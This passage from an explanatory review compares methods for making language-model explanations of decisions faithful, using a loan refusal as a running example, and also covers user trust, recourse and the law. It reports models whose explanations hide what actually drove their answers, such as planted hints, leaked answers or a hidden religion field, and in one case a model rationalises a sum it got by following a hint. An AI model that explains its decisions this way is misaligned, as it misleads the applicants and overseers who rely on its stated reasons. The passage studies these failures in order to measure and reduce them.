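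To apply this to the loan record, suppose the lender's model also writes its own letters. The concepts are then the four fields, and the result depends on what the first letter cites.

| First letter cites | Fields deleted | Risk on the second run | Second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term and income | Savings, job | 0.60 | Refused |
| Income only | Term, savings, job | 0.36 | Approved |
| Term and job | Income, savings | 0.44 | Refused |

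In the first row, the method works as intended, since the second decision can depend only on the term and the income. But the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.60 because both deleted fields favoured the applicant. Refusal letters mostly cite reasons against the applicant, so the deleted fields will often be the helpful ones, and the second run will tend to confirm the refusal.

In the second row, the applicant gets the loan because the letter omitted the term. Luo and colleagues justify changing the decision on the grounds that hidden concepts are often things that shouldn't count, such as gender in hiring. That is a good reason to ignore a planted hint or a person's religion, but not the length of a loan, which should count.

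The third letter cites six years in the job as a reason for refusal, although the job slightly lowered the risk. The method deletes only what the letter doesn't cite, so the job stays in the input, and a second letter written from the reduced input can cite it again. The same would happen with a cited field that had no influence. The method can therefore make an explanation complete, but it can't ensure that the cited fields counted toward the refusal.

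To delete the savings field from this form, the assistant has to remove the whole line, because replacing the value with "unknown" would leave the record unchanged.

### Results on hints and on social bias

Luo and colleagues first tried the method on factual questions with a planted hint. They selected questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B. They measured causal concept faithfulness, which is the correlation between how much a concept affects the answers and how often explanations credit it.

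| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore the hint | Removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The explanations also became more helpful for predicting the models' other answers. Normalized simulatability gain, which measures this, rose from −0.08 to 0.21 for Qwen and from −0.19 to 0.13 for Gemma, though both final intervals reach down to zero. These questions suit the method well because each contains just two concepts, the question and the hint, and the hint is easy to remove.

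The method's 100% score on the planted-hint test overstates what it achieves. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers and 22 of the explanations mention it, which is close to Qwen's actual rate. The method deletes the hint from the other 78 questions, so the model answers them as it did before it saw any hint. Because the hint no longer changes those 78 answers, they drop out of the count and the score is 22 out of 22. This result is guaranteed as long as the model answers the same input in the same way and the assistant marks the explanations correctly. The model's explanations don't mention the hint any more often than before, and the model still follows the hint in the 22 remaining cases.

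The second experiment used 100 questions from a benchmark for social bias. Each question describes two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as age or disability, and asks something the text doesn't answer. In one, a woman in a wheelchair and a woman with blonde hair sit on a conference panel, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. Luo and colleagues also tested modular prompting, an older technique in which the model splits a question into parts and answers each part in a separate conversation that contains only the facts needed for that part.

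| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to cite its real reasons | Modular | Removal | Removal and modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The gains are much smaller here, and the intervals overlap. The change is clearer in the number of hidden concepts, which have a much larger effect than the explanations imply. Removal cut that number from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but it rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller Qwen model.

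The smaller model did badly because it credited concepts inconsistently. If a model credits a concept in a share $p$ of its explanations, two explanations of the same question disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability averaged 11.4% for the smaller Qwen model, 7.7% for the larger one and 6.2% for Gemma. A lender would have the same problem if its model cited only income in one letter and both income and loan term in the next. The lender would then approve or refuse the same applicant depending on which letter the model wrote first.

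### Influence that survives deletion

The last model call doesn't receive the deleted fields, but they may already have affected which fields are left. Suppose our form also gives the applicant's religion, and the lender's model leans towards refusing members of one religion. For such an applicant, it cites the term and the income. The method deletes the religion, the savings and the job, and the second run gives a risk of 0.60. For an applicant of another religion whose other four fields are the same, the model leans towards approval and cites the savings and the job, and the second run gives a risk of 0.20. The religion decided both results by affecting which fields the model cited, although neither second run received it.

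Luo and colleagues argue that earlier methods still let a hidden concept influence the answer. In modular prompting, it can affect the choice of sub-questions, because the model sees the whole input when it chooses them. In another technique, the model writes a program whose output is the answer, but a hidden concept can influence which program it writes. In the removal method, it could similarly influence the choice of reasons. There would be less scope for this if the first letter discussed every permitted field, including those that helped.

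Related fields can also reveal a deleted one, as the drug reveals a patient's diagnosis, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. If the form gave the applicant's age, deleting it would still leave six years in the same job, which rules out a 19-year-old. Deletion can also weaken the effect of a field that stays. Our applicant's term adds less to the risk when the income is unknown, so deleting the income weakens the reason given in a letter that cites only the term.

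Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show that a model can reveal a person's gender even after removing every explicit mention of it. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B could each send a rewritten version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either outright in its rewritten cases, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them, while Qwen left them in 78%.

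The same study supports using a new conversation in the fourth step. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the model made when race and gender were missing from the start. For GPT-4.1, the average gap was 3.85 on a log-odds scale, where 0 means no difference. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised the gap to 4.64, and telling it to imagine that it didn't know them raised it to 9.24. The gap was 7.25 even when a redacted version of the case followed the full one in the same conversation. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from what the model would have decided without the information.

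### Steering the explanation towards what mattered

The second strategy leaves the decision alone. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, first let the model answer, then measure how much each token (a word or part of a word) in the question contributed to that answer. They do this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the answer's score and traces it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs. While the model writes its explanation, they make it attend more to the tokens that scored highly:

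$$A'^{(l)}_i=A^{(l)}_i+\alpha R_i$$

Here $A^{(l)}_i$ is the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $i$, $R_i$ is the token's relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. Suppose the "48" in the loan term has a relevance of 1 and normally gets 0.02 of the attention, while the "six" in the job field has a relevance of 0.1 and gets 0.03. With $\alpha=0.06$, attention to the "48" rises to 0.08 and attention to the "six" rises to 0.036, so the model is more likely to write about the loan term.

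Alon and colleagues intervened in layers 17 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B because the model begins to favour a particular answer there. They tested the method on planted hints, using 1,000 questions per kind of hint, all of which had a hint that changed the model's answer. The table shows how often explanations reflected the hint, first without the intervention and then with it. In the direct prompt, they asked the model for the true reason and for any hint from outside the question.

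| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B, general prompt | Llama, direct prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B, general prompt | Qwen, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 36.1 → 47.7% | 59.4 → 65.6% | 66.3 → 69.1% | 82.9 → 83.2% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 8.6 → 15.9% | 48.3 → 62.3% | 14.1 → 29.6% | 12.5 → 30.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 3.0 → 10.0% | 7.2 → 13.4% | 11.6 → 22.3% | 13.4 → 20.6% |
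| Answer in grading code | 2.8 → 10.7% | 24.5 → 25.8% | 14.4 → 17.3% | 9.8 → 17.1% |

The intervention helped in every case, but most explanations still left the hint out. For Llama, asking directly about the hint often helped more than the intervention. But a lender doesn't usually know there is a hint to ask about, and asking anyway may lead the model to name something that had no effect.

One example shows the intervention at its best. The question was to estimate 153 + 44, and a hint gave the answer as between 700 and 899. The model followed the hint. In its ordinary explanation, it calculated the sum as 197 and then claimed that 197 lies between 700 and 899. With the intervention, it wrote that it had been able to "access the correct answer through the system".

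The source of a hint also affected how often Llama credited it. With the general prompt, Llama credited the hint in 21.2% of the cases where a Stanford professor's hint had changed the answer, but in only 2.3% of the cases where a taxi driver's hint had. The intervention raised these rates to 43.8% and 13.0%.

If the strength $\alpha$ is too high, the explanations become repetitive. Alon and colleagues count an explanation as repetitive if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct. They set $\alpha$ to 0.06 for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen, the points where the number of repetitive explanations began to rise sharply. In one repetitive explanation, Qwen wrote over and over that a Stanford professor's answer was incorrect.

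A variant adjusts the strength for each explanation and keeps rewriting it until the share of different words falls between 35% and 45%. It raised the rate for grading code from 10.7% to 34.0% and for unauthorised access from 15.9% to 32.0%, using about seven drafts per explanation. Some of that gain may have required less readable text, since the target range includes texts that count as repetitive under the 40% rule.

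### Telling the model which words mattered

A model can also receive the measurements as ordinary feedback. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) describes SR-NLE, a system in which a model answers a question, explains its answer, gets a list of the five most important words in the input, and revises its explanation up to three times. Wang and Atanasova tested it by inserting an adjective or adverb into a question. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changed but the explanation didn't contain the inserted word. The table gives averages for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets.

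| Feedback | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's own written critique | 47.6% |
| Five words the model itself rated as important | 37.2% |
| Five words chosen from its attention | 36.0% |
| Five words chosen by integrated gradients, an attribution method | 36.3% |

The model's own list worked nearly as well as the measured ones. Wang and Atanasova take this to mean that models can identify what matters in their input without special tools. Another possible explanation is that the inputs were short, so any list of five words covers a good part of the text. On our form, such a list could cover all four fields. The revised explanations were also longer, which makes them more likely to contain the inserted word by chance. But the written critique produced the longest texts and the smallest improvement, so length can't fully explain the results.

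Neither method shows the model whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Alon and colleagues use relevance scores from 0 to 1, and Wang and Atanasova drop the sign so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel out. In our applicant's case, the feedback could list "savings" as important without showing that it lowered the risk. A model that then added the savings to a refusal letter would probably present them as a reason for refusing, a mistake that weaker models already make even when given a full SHAP table.

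### Searching for an explanation that scores well

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, start from a different test: if a reason was important, contradicting it should change the answer. A model that is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer replies "no", because like poles repel. If the question begins by stating that like poles attract, the reply becomes "yes". The score is

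$$S=f(X)-f(X\mid\neg E)$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's output for the input $X$, such as the probability it gives its original answer, and $\neg E$ is the opposite of the explanation. A second language model proposes an explanation, sees its score, and tries to write a better one. An early version, *FaithLM* (2024), allowed 20 rounds and stopped sooner if the answer flipped. It used GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 to explain the answers of two smaller models, and the scores rose well above those of ordinary self-explanations.

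Unlike the deletion tests, this test can handle reasons that appear nowhere in the input, such as the fact about magnets. On a loan application, that becomes a weakness. Suppose the proposed explanation is "you missed two payments". Any lender would welcome its opposite, "the applicant has never missed a payment", so adding that to the form might well turn the refusal into an approval. The invented reason would then get a high score, although the form has no field for missed payments and the model can't have used one. Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the score is a sound estimate of faithfulness. But a lender would still have to check each explanation against the record, since the search looks for the explanation whose opposite most changes the model's output.

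### One line of reasoning for both

If the explanation comes after the answer, the model can invent reasons to suit it. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, have the model write a short reasoning sequence first, then produce the answer and the explanation separately from it:

$$\text{answer}=M(H,R,\text{"ANSWER"})\qquad\qquad\text{explanation}=M(H,R,\text{"EXPLAIN"})$$

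$M$ is the model, $H$ is the conversation so far, and $R$ is the reasoning sequence. The model generates each output without access to the other, so it can't adjust one to match the other.

One experiment used real US mortgage applications and a decision tree of invented approval rules. For one applicant, the reasoning sequence was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits meant that the loan was more than 79% of the property's value and that the income, age and debt were not above their limits, and the last digit meant approval. The decision in the answer matched the one in the explanation 82 to 88% of the time without a reasoning sequence and, for all five models tested, every time with one.

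Such agreement doesn't mean either output is correct. On a harder task with abstract numbers, the answers were right only 72 to 88% of the time, but the explanations nearly always contained the same errors. To see where the agreement came from, Cahlik and colleagues flipped digits in one model's reasoning sequence, and almost all the changes appeared in both outputs. That is good evidence that the model relied on the sequence, even though its input still included the application.

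The design does not determine what the digits depend on. A model could write "income too low" because of the applicant's grammar, and the verdict and the letter would match, but the reason would be wrong. Cahlik and colleagues could teach their models correct digits because they had written the approval rules themselves. A lender whose decisions don't follow known rules has no correct digits to train on.

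Select-then-predict models, which predate today's chatbots, went further in one respect. One network selected a few words or fields, and a second network made the prediction from those alone. If the first network passed on only "Loan term: 48 months", the second received no other text from the form. But the first network received the whole form, so its choice of field could convey information about the rest. It could learn to pass on the job field whenever the full form pointed to refusal, and the second network could learn to refuse whenever it received that field. The explanation would then list exactly what the second network received but still be useless to the applicant.

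### Guarantees, access and cost

| Method | What it guarantees | Access it needs | Extra work for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The final run can't see fields that the first letter left out, if the assistant makes no mistakes | Prompts only | One more decision and about three calls to the assistant |
| Faithfulness Serum | Nothing for a single letter | The model's internals | One backward pass, or about seven drafts with adjustable strength |
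| SR-NLE | Nothing for a single letter | Prompts only, or internals for measured word lists | One word list and up to three revisions |
| FaithLM | Nothing for a single letter; the search raises the measured score | Prompts, and ideally answer probabilities | Up to 20 rounds of about three calls each |
| Shared reasoning sequence | The answer and the explanation can't see each other | Training on examples with known reasoning | One short sequence |
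| Select-then-predict | The prediction uses only the selected parts | Training two networks | Very little |

A lender that rents a commercial model can't alter the model's attention, so it must use a method that works through prompts. Removal takes about five calls instead of one, a small expense for a mortgage decision. Before using removal, the lender should decide which fields are legitimate grounds for a decision. It can withhold the others from the start, in a new conversation and with the pronouns removed. If the first letter then omits a legitimate field that mattered, the lender should correct the letter instead of deleting the field.

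## What readers can do with a grounded explanation

Grounding is meant to give readers an explanation they can use. Our applicant should be able to understand why the lender refused the loan, check the reasons, decide how far to trust them, and contest the refusal or get a different answer next time. A letter can help with one of these tasks without helping with the others.

### Understanding the reasons

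People generally find text easier to follow than charts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts made with methods such as SHAP and LIME. Everyone saw each chart twice, once with a short description of the task and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 out of 5 without the explanation and 3.96 with it. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

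These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, since the study didn't test comprehension. The rise in felt understanding accounted statistically for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. If that reflects cause and effect, a text that gave people a false sense of understanding would presumably raise their trust too. The explanations also contained information that the charts didn't. One, about a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards, mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust such heatmaps in general but doesn't help them understand this one.

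The SHAPstories study by Martens and colleagues tested comprehension. According to the summary by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, general users found the narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but their agreement with the model's decisions did not change.

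The benefit depends on the reader. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with generic text, and charts with text adapted to the context. Laypeople rated the explanations more understandable at each step, while experts gained little from the adapted text because they could already read the charts. Refusal letters go to laypeople, so they are among the documents where a narrative should help most.

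### How NEURON got its scores

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and then writes an explanation for clinicians. A language model (gpt-oss:20b), not people, rated each text on four "human-aligned" criteria. The system's narratives averaged 0.81 across the four, and SHAP averaged 0.56.

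| Criterion | SHAP, as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Usefulness and sensemaking account for about 85% of the gap. The two kinds of explanation are practically equal on faithfulness, which here means that the text reflects the supplied inputs without inventing causes. The comparison also favoured the narratives, because the model that wrote them had the patient's clinical notes and a set of medical thresholds as well as the SHAP values.

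The scores are averages over 30 runs, but all the narratives used the same patient's data, so the narrow ranges around the averages reflect variation between runs, not between patients. In a separate check, the narratives gave the right name, value and direction for only about 72% of the required items. A smaller model the researchers tried sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the record showed neither. The 0.81 is one language model's rating of another's prose, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues have yet to test the system with clinicians, which they plan to do next.

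### Citations and trust

Citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even when they don't support it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw answers with reference links, which were either valid or invalid (broken, wrong or invented). The links raised trust, and their validity made no difference. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

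By contrast, people trusted an answer less when colours marked how confident the AI was in each passage, even if some passages were marked as high-confidence. A lender that is careful enough to write "savings: not stated" might therefore lose some trust, while a competitor gains trust by adding references just for show.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised it no more than one. The two studies differ on whether readers trust answers with bad citations less than answers with valid ones, perhaps because a link from someone else's question is easier to recognise as irrelevant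 than an invented link on the right subject.

Few people check an answer's citations. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), although they only had to hover over a citation to see its web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but it isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports higher rates for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even for chatbots whose references were less accurate.

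People may be more likely to check the evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they also saw a written explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to the sources and did so only 22 to 28% of the time. But participants in the 2026 study used the documents less often when they had a written explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People may therefore check less when an explanation reads well, even though it is supposed to help them check.

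Our applicant is in a better position than most of these people, because they can check "your income is 2,400 a month" without clicking on anything. But they can't check "your income raised the risk" in the same way. If the figures in a letter are correct, the applicant may also trust the claims that are harder to confirm. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it is worrying that invented links raised trust as much as real ones.

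### Whether an explanation helps people judge a decision

Trust helps a reader only if it is higher for good decisions than for bad ones. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

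The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. The share of people who did better than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23 to 24% with persuasive ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

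In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribe blood products before operations accepted a system's advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Higher acceptance is an improvement if the advice is good, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

In the first of these studies, GPT-4o explained its own predictions, so the result may not apply to narratives based on an attribution table. Still, a grounded explanation of a wrong prediction can contain the same kinds of facts as one of a right prediction. A loan officer who reads that a 48-month term raised the risk learns how the model treated the term, but needs other evidence to decide whether the model was right to treat it that way.

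### Changing the outcome

What the applicant probably wants most is to know what to do differently. Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing only what it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Let $x$ be the refused application, $D$ the decision rule, and $\Delta$ the set of cited fields that the applicant may change. Then

$$\mathrm{RV}=1\iff D(y)=\text{approve for some }y\text{ that differs from }x\text{ only in }\Delta$$

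The second lender from earlier refuses anyone who asks to borrow for more than 36 months and anyone who earns less than 2,500 a month. We assume for now that our applicant is willing to accept a shorter loan.

| The letter cites | The applicant | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Asks for 36 months | Refused, because income is still 2,400 |
| Income | Finds work at 2,500 a month | Refused, because the term is still 48 months |
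| Term and income | Changes both | Approved |

The first two letters are true and grounded, and they name a reason that was enough for the refusal, but they are still bad advice. At our original lender, a letter citing only the term could well have been good advice, since the model's predicted risk falls to 0.26 when it isn't given the term. The applicant can't tell from the letter which kind of lender wrote it.

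In general, a letter has to cite at least one changeable field from every reason that would justify the refusal by itself, but it doesn't always have to give every reason. Suppose a lender refuses long loans to people with low incomes or unknown savings. A letter that cites only the long term and the low income still works, because a shorter term removes both reasons.

Whether the term is changeable depends on what the applicant wants. If they need four years because they can't afford larger instalments, a 36-month loan is a different request. In that case, no letter from the second lender can give them recourse by this definition, and the lender would help them most by saying so in its letter.

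Arunkumar applied the definition to 141,750 explanations that 20 language models gave for refusals by seven rule systems. Some of the systems cover computer access, and others cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, citing one correct reason almost never gave recourse. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for such a refusal, 37% would have left the person refused again.

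When a refusal had more than one possible reason, the strongest commercial models gave recourse in 92 to 99% of cases, and open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84%. These rates are optimistic, because an explanation counts as giving recourse if some change to the fields it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't mention that change. When explanations from three small models had to specify exactly what to change, more than 80% proposed something usable, but following the advice worked only 17 to 21% of the time.

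Checking whether an explanation's reasons are correct is a poor test of whether it gives recourse. Three language models acting as judges rated 84 to 89% of explanations as correct, but those ratings were barely better than chance at identifying the ones that gave recourse (0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, they scored between 0.67 and 0.97. A lender that uses a language model to review its letters should therefore ask it that question, after testing how accurately the model answers it.

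The simplest remedy was to tell the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had been below 90%, though most of the small ones also cited more irrelevant facts. Giving three small models the full list of reasons, computed from the rules, worked better and brought their average to 95%. A lender with fixed rules can easily compute this list. One with a risk model would have to search for changes that bring the predicted risk below its limit, then run the model on them before putting them in a letter.

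### What the law requires

US law doesn't require lenders to offer recourse, but it does require them to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal accurately. If a model refused our applicant because of spelling mistakes and the letter cited income, the letter would not comply, even if it gave the correct figure of 2,400 from the form. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted, so it can leave out the invented mechanisms that language models tend to add.

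A compliant letter can also fail to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that if the lender stops at four reasons, as the official guidance suggests, an applicant with five independent grounds for refusal could correct all four and be refused again.

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Van den Bulck and colleagues explain that Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act was originally due to apply generally from August 2026, but the EU has been revising the dates for high-risk systems, so a lender should check which date applies to it.

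An unfaithful letter would probably fail under Article 86 too. The quoted words don't mention accuracy, but an explanation that names the wrong elements hardly explains the main ones. The US wording is clearer on this point. Article 86 also requires an explanation of what the AI system did, which a list of fields leaves out. Our lender could add, "A computer model estimated the risk, and we refuse every application above 0.40."

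| Letter | US credit rules | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk was too high" | Fails: no specific reason | Probably fails: no main elements |
| Quotes the income correctly, but the income had no effect | Fails: not a factor behind the refusal | Probably fails |
| Cites only the term, at the second lender | Doubtful: omits a principal reason | Doubtful: omits a main element |
| Cites term and income, and both mattered | Meets the duty to give reasons | Meets it if the letter also explains the model's role |

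These are interpretations of the wording, and a court might decide the doubtful cases differently. An explanation also has to be clear. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations EU data protection law requires, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and one called them "too difficult for me". They considered the plots partly suitable for contesting a decision, since a customer would at least know where to ask further questions. One conceded that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

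An unfaithful letter is harder to contest than a confusing one. An applicant told that their income was too low will send in payslips, and the lender will confirm that the income is 2,400 and that the refusal stands. The spelling mistakes would not come up. The applicant has only one application and one decision, so the lender, or a regulator with access to the model, has to change the inputs to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones.
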